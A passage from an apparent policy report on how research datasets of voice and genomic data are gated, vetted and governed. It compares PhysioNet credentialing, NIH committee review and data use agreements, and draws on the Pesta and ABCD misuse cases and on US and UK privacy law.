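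At a click-through gate like this, software checks that an account holder has accepted the terms. The data holder accepts the person's stated name, employer and purpose without checking them. For example, CLEAR Global's licence allows only non-commercial use, but a company employee can accept the terms in the same way as a student.

The gate gives CLEAR Global a record of who has downloaded the data. When a speaker asks for a recording to be deleted, the organisation can notify people who already have a copy, although it can't force them to delete it. It couldn't notify them if the data could be downloaded without a login.

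CLEAR Global publishes real recordings with each speaker's year of birth, country, gender, education and language variety. Bridge2AI-Voice releases its audio only to applicants approved by a committee, but its participants have also disclosed illnesses, so identifying them could do more harm. Even so, a speaker of a little-used dialect may be easy to identify from the details CLEAR Global publishes.

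Applicants for two voice datasets from 2026 must provide more information. *PROCESS-2* (2026), a collection for detecting early cognitive impairment, also uses a Hugging Face gate, but applicants must state their affiliation and intended research. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, releases its text openly but its audio only to vetted researchers who submit a short proposal. Owners can also require documents, as with one Hugging Face dataset whose applicants must link to proof that they have completed a research ethics course. The label "gated" is therefore a poor guide to how carefully anyone checks applicants.

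### Proving identity and completing training

PhysioNet vets applicants through a process it calls credentialing. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, applicants submit information about themselves and their research, and a staff member verifies that they have a legitimate interest in the data. Staff may email a reference and wait for a reply. An institutional email address helps, as does a linked ORCID record, a public profile that researchers keep when they change jobs.

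The profile is useful because parts of it come from other organisations. ORCID (2022) explains that PhysioNet's reviewers look at who added each entry. An affiliation that a university added is better evidence than one the applicant typed in.

Training is a separate step that only some datasets require. Applicants take a free online course on research with human data, and PhysioNet can confirm the result with the course provider. Users of Bridge2AI-Voice must be credentialed and sign an agreement, but version 2.0.1 carried the note "No training required". A user of its features may therefore have passed an identity check without any training in handling sensitive data.

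Staff can give each application only limited attention. In 2022 they typically reviewed about 350 a week. Ten minutes on each would have taken 58 hours a week, more than one full-time job. Applicants may also have to write very little about their plans. For a course on machine learning in healthcare, MIT (2025) told students to name their professor as a reference and to write at least 20 words about their research area. This is reasonable for a class exercise on a well-known dataset, but a reviewer has little chance of spotting a bad project from 20 words.

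Credentialing falls between registered and controlled access. A person looks at each applicant and briefly at the purpose, but no committee judges whether the project should go ahead. Bridge2AI-Voice calls its contract the Registered Access Agreement, which places its feature tier on the registered side. The project seems to have settled on this arrangement during 2025. Johnson, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues (2025) released version 1.1 of *Bridge2AI-Voice* under PhysioNet's "restricted access" label, which had become "credentialed access" by version 2.0.1.

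### Asking a data access committee

NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) is one of the main American repositories for genetic data linked to health records. Lewis, Clayton and colleagues describe in *Navigating data sharing in research* how a committee at NIH's genome institute handles requests for such data. They write as members of eMERGE, a network of ten American sites that had to deposit its own participants' data.

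Before anyone applies, the institution that deposits a dataset certifies what the participants' consent allows, such as research on health in general or on one disease. An applicant then describes a project. According to McIntire, applicants to NIH must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, and their institution must authorise the request. A committee checks whether the project fits the certified limits and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. If it approves the request, the applicant and institution sign an agreement that makes them liable for misuse. To renew access or close the project, the researcher reports on how the team used the data, what it published and whether anything went wrong.

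NIH also publishes the requests, so outsiders can compare a paper with the project that the committee approved. This check works only if the user publishes their work.

The committee still has to trust that an applicant's plan reflects what they intend, that the university knows its own staff, and that researchers will report their own mistakes. Consent forms also give it only a loose standard for judging a plan, because they often allow broad use and many participants do not understand them well. Participants usually sign at the start of a study, and the law may change afterwards. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, after which a record of an abortion could expose a woman to new legal risks.

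While eMERGE controlled its own data, it ran a more demanding review. Researchers circulated a short description of each planned paper and ticked a box if the work could stigmatise a group. If they ticked it, the proposal went to the steering committee, which could consult outside experts and community members. Any site could withhold its participants from a particular analysis, and outside researchers had to work with someone in the network. None of these checks applies once the data are in NIH's repository. The network can advise the federal committee but cannot bind it. The federal committee's members must all be federal employees, so nobody from an affected community can sit on it.

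Lewis and colleagues think that NIH's checks offer "substantial protection", but the network added its own safeguards. It agreed not to extract diagnosis and treatment codes for elective abortion, gender transition or suspected child abuse from patients' records. It also merged racial and ethnic categories with fewer than ten people. A committee can't release codes that were never extracted, but these choices also make some groups harder to study.

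In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy that would set minimum requirements for controlled access (NIH, 2025). A repository would have to review requests in advance, authenticate requesters, restrict sharing with "countries of concern" and meet a security standard. A site that only registers its users would not qualify. The draft would require these controls for biometric identifiers, but it defines them as voice prints and similar patterns "enrolled in a biometric system", so an ordinary research recording might not count. A dataset like Bridge2AI-Voice would probably be covered anyway, because the draft also applies to personal health data.

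### Four users at three gates

The table shows what each gate does to four kinds of user, assuming that they can download the data once they get in.

| User | Accepting terms | Credentialing | Committee review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless researcher | Gets in | Gets in, perhaps after training | Gets in, with security rules to follow |
| Student borrowing a colleague's login | Has little need to borrow one | Gets in unless someone notices | Gets in if the colleague shares the login or a copy |
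| Company with an undeclared purpose | Gets in | Gets in with a plausible reference and story | Needs a signatory and a cover project that fits the consent |
| Determined attacker | Gets in with a new account | Needs a false identity or an accomplice | Needs a false affiliation or an eligible accomplice |

None of the gates reliably stops the company, the attacker, the careless researcher or the student. The stricter ones mainly make misuse harder and riskier for the company and the attacker, and do much less about the other two.

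Honest, qualified researchers pass any fair review, but they can still be careless with data. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) responds to inquiries from users who want to analyse sensitive data, such as the MIMIC hospital records, with AI tools. It forbids outside services that retain the data, recommends models that run locally, and leaves researchers responsible for complying. Training might prevent some careless mistakes, but withholding data is more dependable. Someone given only the Bridge2AI-Voice features, and not the recordings, cannot accidentally upload a patient's recording to a chatbot.

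Whether a student borrows a login depends on how hard it is to get access legitimately. PhysioNet requires each user of credentialed data to obtain individual access, and does not allow sharing within a team or class. Students can qualify by naming a supervisor as their reference, so borrowing a login mostly saves them a week or two of waiting. A quick official route probably prevents more borrowing than a stern warning does. At NIH, where only senior researchers can apply, a junior colleague has more reason to work around the rules. But a reviewer who checked the account holder months earlier cannot know who is using the account, or who later receives a copy of the data.

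Vetting a company relies on the company being truthful about its purpose. Suppose a firm wants the Bridge2AI-Voice recordings to train a speech synthesiser. If it says so, a committee can refuse. If it proposes a study of Parkinson's disease instead, the committee sees an ordinary medical project. But the firm still has to make a false statement and find someone to sign for it, which will deter firms that fear a lawsuit or a scandal. Where access requires only a click, the firm doesn't have to state a purpose at all.

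The Pesta case, in which a professor obtained children's brain data for a group of race researchers, shows how people can prepare such a cover story. Emails that came out in court show that the group coached Pesta on how to apply. He told NIH that the project would compare brain size and cognitive ability in men and women. John Fuerst, a graduate student in the group, had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

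Vetting did stop some of the same people in Britain. Authorities there denied another member, Emil Kirkegaard, and several European colleagues access to the country's genetic repository because they were "not bona fide researchers". NIH did not have to assess Kirkegaard because an eligible professor applied instead. Credential checks can turn away people who apply in their own names, but they are weak against people who can recruit an eligible applicant.

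An attacker can also invent the job, as the researcher in China did to get the ABCD data. NIH says it has since made changes that will prevent a repeat. Asking the university to confirm an applicant's affiliation would stop the simplest version of this fraud, but not an attacker who had stolen a real researcher's account.

NIH now has stricter rules for access to the ABCD data. Applicants must train in responsible use and pass a test. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* adds that they must belong to an accredited institution, use highly secure computers and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. These rules should help prevent careless use and keep out repeat offenders. They might not have stopped Pesta, who worked at a state university and was still only under investigation when NIH approved the request. To screen out a similar applicant, NIH would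 have to consider open investigations as well as proven misconduct.

### Consistency, delay and exclusion

Committees usually ask whether the project fits the consent and whether the applicant and institution are genuine, according to Lewis and colleagues, who cite a 2024 global survey of committee members. Two committees can ask the same questions and still disagree. One might accept a study of voice and mood as health research, while another sees it as work on a product for screening job applicants. The most direct way to measure such disagreement would be to send identical applications to several committees and compare their decisions.

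NIH approved Pesta's second request while it was still investigating the use of the first dataset, which offers a rough comparison of this kind. McIntire asked why, and NIH did not answer. The most likely explanation is that whoever approved the second request did not know about the first problem or did not think that it counted. Either way, reading the new application carefully would not have been enough, because the warning was in another file. One failure is little evidence of how often committees disagree over ordinary requests, but it suggests that they should share information about applicants.

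Waiting times can vary widely even at the same repository. In April 2022 PhysioNet (2022) warned that credentialing could take up to 45 days because of a backlog. Credentialing now usually takes one to two weeks, with no faster track for urgent work, and a reference who overlooks an email can delay an application. These times cover only the check on the applicant. Controlled access to the Bridge2AI-Voice audio also requires a committee's decision and an institution's signature, and a university's legal office may add further delay.

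Vetting is most likely to exclude people without an institutional affiliation. A retired speech therapist, a patient group or a programmer working alone may have no official email address and nobody obvious to name as a reference. Junior researchers cannot apply to NIH themselves. All of Us, a large American health study, has a public tier that needs no login, but *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* reports that the study requires an agreement with the user's institution for access to its more detailed data. A scientist whose university has not signed must first persuade it to sign. NIH also bars institutions in countries of concern, regardless of the merits of the scientist or the project.

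A committee's refusal rate would miss most of this exclusion, because people who know they are ineligible rarely apply. A better measure would compare the users of a gated dataset with people who work on similar open data, by country, type of institution and career stage.

### Whether the tiers cost more than they protect

Critics of tiered access can argue that it burdens honest applicants the most. A dishonest professor has the right title and can write a plausible proposal, while an honest student or a scientist at a poorer university may struggle to be approved. If determined attackers get access anyway, the main effect of vetting could be to reduce the amount of good research.

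Fragmented access is a particular concern in voice research. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of the websites of voice AI health companies, identifies the lack of large, diverse and accessible voice datasets as a key barrier to public research and finds that it also affects start-ups. *HUPA*, which introduces a collection of healthy and disordered Spanish voices, describes existing collections as fragmented in their access conditions, recording methods and accompanying information. A team that wants to test a Parkinson's detector on five collections may need five approvals. If it tests on only one, it may publish a detector that fails on other accents or microphones, which would harm patients from the groups missing from that collection.

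The feature tier is enough for a study of pitch or speaking rate, but many current speech models take the sound wave itself as input. A researcher who wants to use one of those models has to apply to the committee.

Defenders of tiers can reply that gated data still support much research, as the many papers from the ABCD Study show. Without a gate, some holders would release nothing. *PROCESS-2*, for instance, treats open release of its raw audio as ethically inappropriate, so without the application form, researchers would probably have no access to the recordings.

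Equity can also be an argument for gated access. People who fear exposure may refuse to take part in research, leaving them poorly represented in the resulting datasets. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that study enrolment is lower in states with restrictive abortion laws, and transgender participants in eMERGE told interviewers that they worried about malicious people getting their data. Trustworthy access controls could encourage such people to take part. Lewis and colleagues also suggest letting participants join a study while opting out of outside sharing, which shrinks the shared dataset but may make the study itself more representative.

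This reply holds only if the vetting deserves participants' trust. If participants join because they believe a committee will keep bad actors out, but the committee mostly checks job titles, then they have agreed to take part because of a promise the committee cannot keep. Defenders of gated access need evidence that vetting prevents misuse, and critics need evidence that the excluded researchers would have done valuable work.

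The balance probably differs between tiers. For someone with a university address, credentialing takes a week or two and gives the data holder a verified name, which seems reasonable for access to detailed health information. A slower review is easier to defend for raw clinical speech, because patients cannot change their voices after a leak. It is hard to justify making people without a university post wait indefinitely for either, when the repository could accept other proof of identity or offer supervised access.

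Some of the delay also protects nobody, such as the time researchers spend proving their identity to several repositories after one has already checked it. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health designed its Passport standard to let people carry verified identities and permissions between repositories. Wider use of it would leave committees more time to review what applicants plan to do with the data, which is the new part of each application.

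## Data use agreements, clause by clause

Once a researcher has downloaded a dataset, the data holder relies mainly on the data use agreement to control what happens to it. Two American agreements show how much these contracts can differ. Researchers accept a Registered Access Agreement with eight short clauses to use the feature tier of Bridge2AI-Voice, which contains measurements computed from patients' recordings. For controlled genetic data from NIH, a researcher and their institution accept the Data Use Certification, a much longer contract that NIH revised for access starting 25 January 2025.

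The table compares their main terms. The Bridge2AI-Voice terms are those attached to version 2.0.1 of the dataset.

| Clause | Bridge2AI-Voice | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | No attempts, and no actions likely to lead to identification | No attempts, and no facial images or similar reconstructions |
| Contact | None with participants | None with participants or their families |
| Passing data on | Only to the research team, collaborators with their own agreement, service providers and auditors, or as the law requires | Only to approved users, and never for sale |
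| Security | "State-of-the-art" measures and NIH's current standard | NIH's current standard and the institution's own rules |
| Reporting an incident | Immediately | Within 24 hours, with a written report 3 business days later |
| Length of access | No fixed term | One year, renewable |
| Deletion | When the data are no longer useful, on termination or on request | When the project closes |
| Audit by the data holder | None | Investigation after an incident |
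| Stated penalty | None | Suspension or loss of access to all of NIH's controlled genomic data |

### Identifying or contacting people

Users of Bridge2AI-Voice promise not to try to identify participants, and not to do anything they could reasonably expect to lead to identification. The second promise covers carelessness, so a researcher could break it by showing one patient's province, age and rare diagnosis on a conference slide, even without looking for a name.

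Under NIH's older terms, users agreed not to use the data to identify or contact participants. The 2025 terms ban any direct or indirect attempt to do so, and extend the ban to participants' families. Including families matters for genetic data because a genealogy search often finds a participant's cousin before the participant. An ethics board can approve exceptions, such as for a study that needs to contact people again. The Bridge2AI-Voice agreement has no such exception, so a team that wanted to test the features' safety by trying to re-identify people from them would need separate permission.

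Violations of these clauses are hard to detect. Someone who uses their own laptop to compare a research recording with podcasts leaves no trace that the data holder can see. The holder will probably find out only if that person publishes the result, contacts a participant or tells a colleague who reports it. The holder can then end access and demand deletion, but the person will still know who the participant is.

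A ban on identification is also pointless if everyone already knows who the person is. The HeLa cells used in laboratories worldwide come from Henrietta Lacks, whose tumour cells researchers took without her knowledge in 1951. The one-sentence privacy clause in NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* (2013) instead bars users from trying to contact her family.

NIH's contract also binds users to a Certificate of Confidentiality, which legally bars them from disclosing identifiable, sensitive information about a participant in court proceedings, or to people unconnected with the research, without the participant's consent. Exceptions cover disclosures required by laws such as those on reporting infectious diseases, and disclosures for other research that follows federal rules. The certificate protects participants when a litigant or police force demands data from an honest researcher, a danger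 the other clauses mostly don't address. The Bridge2AI-Voice agreement doesn't mention a certificate, although one may apply because NIH funds the project. It allows disclosure where "binding public law" requires it.

### Passing data to other people

The Bridge2AI-Voice agreement lets a researcher share the data with qualified colleagues at the same institution. Collaborators elsewhere must first complete their own agreement, and the researcher must check that they have. The researcher can also send data to companies whose services are integral to the research, as long as they accept equivalent duties of confidentiality and security. This exception could cover a cloud computing provider, but a researcher might also apply it to an online AI tool.

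NIH requires each outside collaborator's institution to submit its own request with the same project title and description. Researchers must describe any cloud service they plan to use. Those who change universities must close the project and reapply from the new university. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) also prohibits users from sharing the data with public AI tools.

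The difference could have mattered in the case of Bryan Pesta, the professor whom NIH suspended for misusing genetic data on young people in Philadelphia. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (6th Cir. 2025), Pesta uploaded part of the data to a DNA-analysis program on a server in the Netherlands. He called his failure to get approval an "oversight" and said that NIH had approved other researchers' use of the same program. NIH counted the upload as unauthorised sharing. Under terms like those of Bridge2AI-Voice, Pesta could have argued that the program was a service integral to the research, though he would still have had to bind its operator to equivalent safeguards.

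NIH learned of the upload from disclosures connected with Pesta's own requests. A user who did not disclose a similar upload would be much harder to catch. A data holder might notice a copy on a public website, but it would not usually detect a transfer between private computers.

### Security standards

Since January 2025, users of controlled genomic data from NIH have had to comply with NIST SP 800-171, a US government cybersecurity standard, according to Penn's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*. In October 2025, Wake Forest CTSI announced in *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* that it had paused access to NIH's controlled data because its systems did not yet meet the standard, which has 110 controls. The pause delayed researchers who had done nothing wrong, but it suggests that a security clause can change behaviour when an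 institution has to vouch for the security of its own computers, even without inspections.

Users of Bridge2AI-Voice agree to follow the security standards that NIH sets for genomic data "from time to time". On a plain reading, a researcher who accepts the agreement individually promises to meet the standard that a whole medical school was struggling to reach, and many users probably don't realise this. The clause does little to protect a laptop holding the data, though it makes it easy to establish that the researcher broke the agreement if the laptop goes missing.

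### Reporting incidents

NIH requires notice of any violation of the agreement, including leaks and unauthorised sharing, within 24 hours of its discovery. Within three business days of that notice, the institution must send a written report that gives the date and nature of the violation, what it has done in response, and how it will prevent another. The researcher must also list violations in an annual update.

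Bridge2AI-Voice requires immediate notice of any known or reasonably suspected data breach, breach of confidentiality or re-identification. The clause covers only these events, so a researcher who discovered that a colleague had used the data for a forbidden purpose, without exposing anyone, would not clearly have to report it.

Both clauses depend on people reporting themselves or their colleagues, so they work best for accidents. A researcher who emails a file to the wrong person has a good reason to report it quickly, because the data holder may be able to help and will probably be lenient. Someone who breaks the rules deliberately has a strong incentive to hide it. NIH reduces this problem somewhat by making the university and all approved users responsible for reporting, including a senior member of the university's IT staff, so an incident can still be reported if one person stays silent.

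Routine reports can also expose a violation that the user doesn't recognise as one. NIH had approved one of Pesta's projects as a study of ancestry and mental health. In the report that closed the project, Pesta described work on genetic scores and intelligence, and NIH used this as evidence of a violation. NIH found another violation when he renewed a project on 29 August 2019 without mentioning a paper that a journal had accepted the day before and published the day after. Pesta thought he had to report only official publications, but NIH disagreed.

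The inquiry began only after researchers at other institutions read the paper and complained in September 2019. If Pesta had not published, NIH would have had only the forms to go on.

### Deleting the data

When an NIH project closes, users must destroy all copies of the data, including copies in the cloud and data derived from the originals, but the institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum it needs to comply with the law, journal policies or its own record-keeping rules. It can use that copy to check the findings but not to answer new questions, and the main privacy and security terms apply until it destroys the copy.

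Under the Bridge2AI-Voice agreement, users may keep the data for as long as it is useful for research. After that, they may keep a copy if the law or an audit requires it, or to "preserve study integrity", a phrase loose enough to justify keeping a copy for years. The agreement does not require users to confirm deletion in writing.

NIH asks researchers to confirm that they have deleted the data, but it can't verify from outside that someone has wiped an old backup drive. Even a direct order may fail. In June 2021, Cleveland State ordered Pesta to destroy his copies and those held by John Fuerst, his research assistant and co-author. Two months later, NIH cited Fuerst's apparent possession of the data and refusal to destroy them as further violations. UK Biobank has also had trouble confirming deletions.

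### Audits and penalties

Neither agreement provides for routine audits. NIH or its appointee may investigate an incident, and users agree to cooperate, but this clause applies only after someone has found a problem. The Bridge2AI-Voice agreement lets users show the data to auditors from funders and regulators but does not give the data holder any right to inspect.

When NIH consulted on its genomic data policy, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2022), a professional body for people who work with health data, called for a strong audit policy with civil and criminal penalties. It also asked NIH to replace "should" with "must" in its rules for repositories. The 2025 certification contains many firm duties, but no routine audits, fines or criminal penalties of its own.

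Loss of access is the main penalty that NIH sets out, and the only one in its *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* (2019). Under the 2025 certification, NIH can suspend a user from all its controlled genomic datasets at once, and an institution that commits repeated violations or ignores NIH's requests may face unspecified "further compliance measures". The Bridge2AI-Voice agreement has no penalty clause, and it mentions termination without specifying who can terminate it or how. PhysioNet, which hosts the features, could presumably block the user's account, but the data holder would have to rely on general contract law for anything more.

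### Whom the agreements bind

The Bridge2AI-Voice agreement binds the researcher who accepts it and makes them responsible for the rest of the team. Accepting it online is not a serious legal weakness, since American courts generally enforce online contracts if the user had clear notice of the terms and did something to accept them, such as ticking a box.

The bigger weakness is that the university hasn't promised anything. A researcher usually has no authority to sign for their employer, so the data holder can't rely on the agreement to make the university search its servers or discipline someone. An individual is also less able than a university to pay substantial damages. (The project does require an institution's sign-off for the raw audio.)

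The agreement's wording also makes it harder to sue. It defines the "Data Provider" as the organisation that grants access, without naming it, and does not specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a case. If a researcher in another country broke the agreement, the parties might first have to argue over who could sue and where.

The researcher, the institution and NIH are parties to the NIH certification. An official with the power to bind the institution signs the request, and the institution certifies that the lead researcher is in good standing. NIH can then hold the institution responsible when the researcher will not cooperate. In the Pesta case, NIH told Cleveland State to make sure that the data were destroyed and to explain how it trained its staff, and expressed concern about whether the university had guided them properly.

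Other universities use contracts that only institutions sign. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and federal agencies, has a template for sharing health data (FDP, 2024) with signature lines for an authorised official on each side. The researcher then usually answers to their employer, which answers to the data holder. This works well if the employer is willing to enforce the terms.

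Even if the signatory can pay, a data holder may recover very little. Contract law mainly compensates the claimant for its own financial loss, and a leak that humiliates 50 patients may cause the holder no loss beyond some staff time. Neither agreement sets a sum that the user must pay for a violation. NIH's contract makes each party liable for its own losses and rules out indemnities, so a university does not promise to cover NIH's costs if participants sue. A court order to stop using the data and delete them would often be more useful than damages, but the holder would need to know who had the copies.

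### What participants can do

The people in a dataset are not parties to either contract. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that person a benefit they could claim, and are especially reluctant to find that intention in government contracts. Participants could argue that a promise not to identify them exists for their protection, but the argument could easily fail because neither agreement gives them a right to enforce it. In England, a 1999 statute lets outsiders enforce some contract terms made for their benefit, although the parties can exclude this right and often do.

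Participants can instead sue under privacy or consumer law, but they generally have to show that they suffered harm. In Dinerstein v. Google, a patient sued Google and the University of Chicago over hospital records that the university had shared without names under a contract that forbade re-identification. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because the patient had not shown a concrete injury. The patient had not plausibly claimed that Google had identified anyone. Someone whose voice helped train a cloning model without their consent might also struggle to show that the model had harmed them in particular.

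Illinois's biometric privacy law is more favourable to claimants. It allows people to sue over the unlawful collection or disclosure of a voiceprint and sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000, so they do not have to prove a financial loss. But the law excludes information that health care providers capture from patients, which would probably rule out many clinical recordings.

Users must tell the data holder about an incident, but neither agreement requires anyone to tell the participants, so they may never learn of it.

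### Laws that add to the contract

Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital can share a "limited data set" for research without each patient's permission, provided the recipient signs a data use agreement. The hospital must remove names, street addresses and other direct identifiers but can keep dates, towns and ZIP codes. The agreement must state who may use the data and for what. Under it, the recipient must not identify or contact patients, and must safeguard the data and report violations.

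HIPAA requires that agreement but leaves much of the enforcement to the hospital. Many universities and technology companies are not covered by HIPAA when they receive research data, so the regulator generally can't fine them for breaking the agreement. The hospital must try to stop the violation and, if that fails, stop sharing data and report the recipient to the government. HIPAA also complicates voice research, because a limited data set can't include "voice prints". The regulation doesn't make clear whether an ordinary recording counts as one, so a cautious hospital may refuse to share raw speech in a limited data set.

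British law also makes some conduct a crime, whatever the contract provides. Section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. Section 170 covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the data controller's consent, and keeping them without consent after obtaining them. Someone who lied about a project to get recordings, or refused to delete them, might commit an offence under that section. Both offences remained in force after the UK's 2025 reform of data protection law.

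The exemptions are fairly broad. A person has a defence if the act was necessary to prevent crime, required by law or justified in the public interest. Journalists and academics who plan to publish also have some protection. Section 172 protects researchers who test whether de-identification works, but they must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, intend no damage or distress, and report a successful re-identification without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible. This makes it safer to test a dataset for weaknesses in Britain than under a contract with no exception for testing.

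A court can impose a fine for either offence but not a prison sentence. In England and Wales, only the data protection regulator or the Director of Public Prosecutions can bring or authorise a case, so neither a participant nor a data holder can start one alone. Section 171 wouldn't cover a company that trained a voice-cloning model without identifying any of the speakers.

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data has a narrower purpose but much heavier penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. It limits transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' data, even if the data are de-identified. The rule took effect in April 2025, and further duties on audits and record-keeping followed that October.

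The rule covers genomic data on more than 100 Americans, biometric identifiers on more than 1,000 and health data on more than 10,000. Bridge2AI-Voice has 1,370 participants, some of them Canadian, so it is well below the health data threshold. It could exceed the biometric threshold, but the rule, like NIH's draft policy, probably doesn't count ordinary research recordings as biometric identifiers.

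Much academic sharing falls outside the rule because it mainly covers commercial dealings, such as sales, licences, employment and supplier contracts, and exempts work under federal grants and contracts. NIH has filled part of this gap with its own restrictions on countries of concern, and NIH (2025) also introduced security standards for repositories consistent with the rule. If an American organisation sells or licenses covered data to a buyer in a foreign country other than the six, the rule requires a contract that forbids resale to those six. Breaking that clause can lead to a federal investigation as well as a contract dispute.

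### How often cases reach court

There is no well-known case of a research data holder winning damages from a recipient for breaking a data use agreement, or of a British court convicting someone of re-identifying a research dataset. British prosecutions for unlawfully obtaining data have typically involved employees who looked up or sold records at work. Some data holders may have settled disputes without any public record, but the usual penalties appear to be suspensions, bans and demands to delete the data.

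The Pesta case reached court only because Pesta sued the university. NIH reported its findings and imposed its three-year ban in May 2021, about 20 months after the first complaints. A university committee then found four kinds of misconduct: unauthorised use of the data, unauthorised research funding, publication without NIH's approval and failure to get ethics approval. A second committee, which included union officials, unanimously agreed that dismissal was justified, and the university fired Pesta in February 2022.

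Pesta claimed that the university had fired him for a controversial paper, in violation of the First Amendment. The trial court held that it had fired him for misconduct with NIH's data. The Sixth Circuit upheld the result in November 2025, in an unpublished opinion that carries limited weight as precedent. The case still shows that breaking a data agreement can give an employer a defensible reason to dismiss a tenured professor, a far heavier penalty than any in the agreement itself.

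NIH also took so long to reach its findings that a company could train and sell several generations of a voice model in that time.

### Whether bans deter misuse

A ban is the strongest deterrent for people who expect to need the data again. As a hypothetical example, suppose a genetics laboratory would lose work worth $1 million if NIH banned it, and NIH would catch a given violation 5% of the time. The expected cost of that violation is 0.05 × $1 million, or $50,000, which is probably more than the laboratory would gain by ignoring a rule. A company that has already downloaded the only dataset it needs might lose nothing from a ban, even if NIH were certain to catch it.

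The fear of dismissal adds to the effect of a ban only if the employer cares about the violation. A university that depends on NIH for data and grants has strong reasons to act, but a data holder would need a credible threat of damages or prosecution to deter a start-up whose managers ordered the misuse.

### Whether agreements only assign blame

A sceptic could argue that data use agreements mainly protect the organisations that write them. The user promises to meet demanding security standards, supervise a team and report every mistake, but the data holder rarely checks whether the user keeps these promises. After a leak, the holder can point to the signed agreement and blame the user. The Bridge2AI-Voice agreement is fairly vulnerable to this criticism because it imposes duties that some users probably can't meet and provides no way to check whether they are met.

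Defenders can reply that an agreement also gives the holder grounds to recall data and investigate, and some evidence supports this. NIH (2018) reports that human DNA sequences had been left by mistake in files of microbial DNA that NIH had published without restrictions. NIH asked 35 approved users who had downloaded the data to destroy their copies, and confirmed that they did. It could do this because it knew who they were and had a continuing relationship with them.

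The recall worked on users who had no reason to resist. Users who do have a reason may refuse, as Fuerst did. The agreement still allowed NIH to treat Fuerst's refusal as a violation and press the university to act, which it could not have done if the data had been freely available.

The reply is weaker on audits. An agreement permits an audit only if it includes a right to inspect, and these two agreements offer at most an investigation after something has gone wrong. Data holders could add a right to random checks, a written certificate of deletion, a fixed payment for serious violations and a clause that lets participants enforce the ban on identification. Universities would probably resist some of these terms, and state universities often can't legally accept open-ended liability, so negotiations could add months to each request. That delay would be hard to justify for a dataset of pitch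 measurements but easier to justify for raw recordings of patients, particularly when the applicant is a company that may never need to request data again.

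## Prohibited uses, copies and trained models

A purpose limit is a term in a data use agreement or licence that restricts what users may do with the data. It may list permitted uses, such as research on one disease, or forbid particular ones, such as cloning a voice. A user can obey a purpose limit while breaking a ban on re-identification, or the reverse. Suppose a team may use patients' recordings only to study Parkinson's disease. An analyst who recognises a voice and looks up the patient's name to check the diagnosis is still studying Parkinson's disease, but has re-identified a participant. A colleague who clones the patients' voices for another purpose breaks the purpose limit without identifying anyone.

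NIH's agreement for controlled genomic data has separate terms for re-identification and misuse. Users may work only on the project NIH approved and need new approval to use the data for anything else. The 2025 terms also let NIH reject or stop a project that has significant potential to harm participants, their families or the groups they belong to, for example through stigma. Users who become aware of such potential must tell NIH within 24 hours. A ban on identification can't prevent this kind of harm, as the ABCD case showed.

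### How current datasets word their bans

Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) so that developers could test whether software that analyses images of people works equally well for different groups. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, all of whom consented. Users may use the photographs to evaluate systems but not to train them, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. They may not infer a person's race, religion or political opinions from a picture, or use the photographs to evaluate systems for emotion recognition, law enforcement or spotting suspicious behaviour. A separate term forbids re-identification, but users can still test face verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person.

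Under those 2025 terms, people registered with a name, an organisation, an email address and an intended use before downloading the files. Sony planned to record these details but not to track what users did with the photographs, so it would have had little chance of noticing if a company trained a face recogniser on them.

Voice datasets have similar clauses. Kasthuri's *BLEEP* (2026) contains recordings of 86 people in the United States and Britain saying swear words and harmless words that sound like them. The maintainer reviews each applicant by hand. Users agree not to re-identify speakers and, in a separate clause, not to use the recordings for voice cloning, speaker verification, surveillance or harassment. They also agree not to use the recordings commercially, but the maintainer can sell commercial licences for the originals to companies, and speakers had to accept this possibility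 to take part. Some other voice licences allow the data to be used only for training AI models and forbid users to imitate the speakers.

Communities sometimes want limits that no standard licence offers. *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (Axios, 2025) describes the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where organisations share datasets on terms they choose. Some communities want only projects in their own region to use their data, and others accept commercial use by anyone except a tech giant. Axios points out that such terms are easier to write than to enforce.

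The way the platform works adds to that difficulty. Mozilla Data Collective's (2025) terms forbid users from trying to identify contributors and limit the use of each dataset to the purposes in its licence. But the licence is a contract between the user and the organisation that provided the dataset, and Mozilla is not a party to it. Mozilla can close the account of a user who breaks a licence, and the user must then delete the data unless the licence allows the user to keep it. A small language community that wanted compensation would probably have to bring its own claim against the user.

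### Recognising speakers without identifying them

A ban on identifying speakers is hard to interpret when the research is about recognising speakers. TidyVoice2026 Challenge's *TidyVoiceX_ASV* (2025), a dataset on the Mozilla platform, contains 457 hours of speech from 4,474 people who each recorded sentences in more than one language for Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. Researchers may use the dataset only for speaker verification, in which software decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and not for speaker identification or to recover anyone's identity.

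The same network can do both verification and identification, because its user chooses whether to compare a recording with one claimed speaker or with 100,000 named ones. The clause can restrict how people use a model, but it can't prevent a model trained for verification from also being good at identification.

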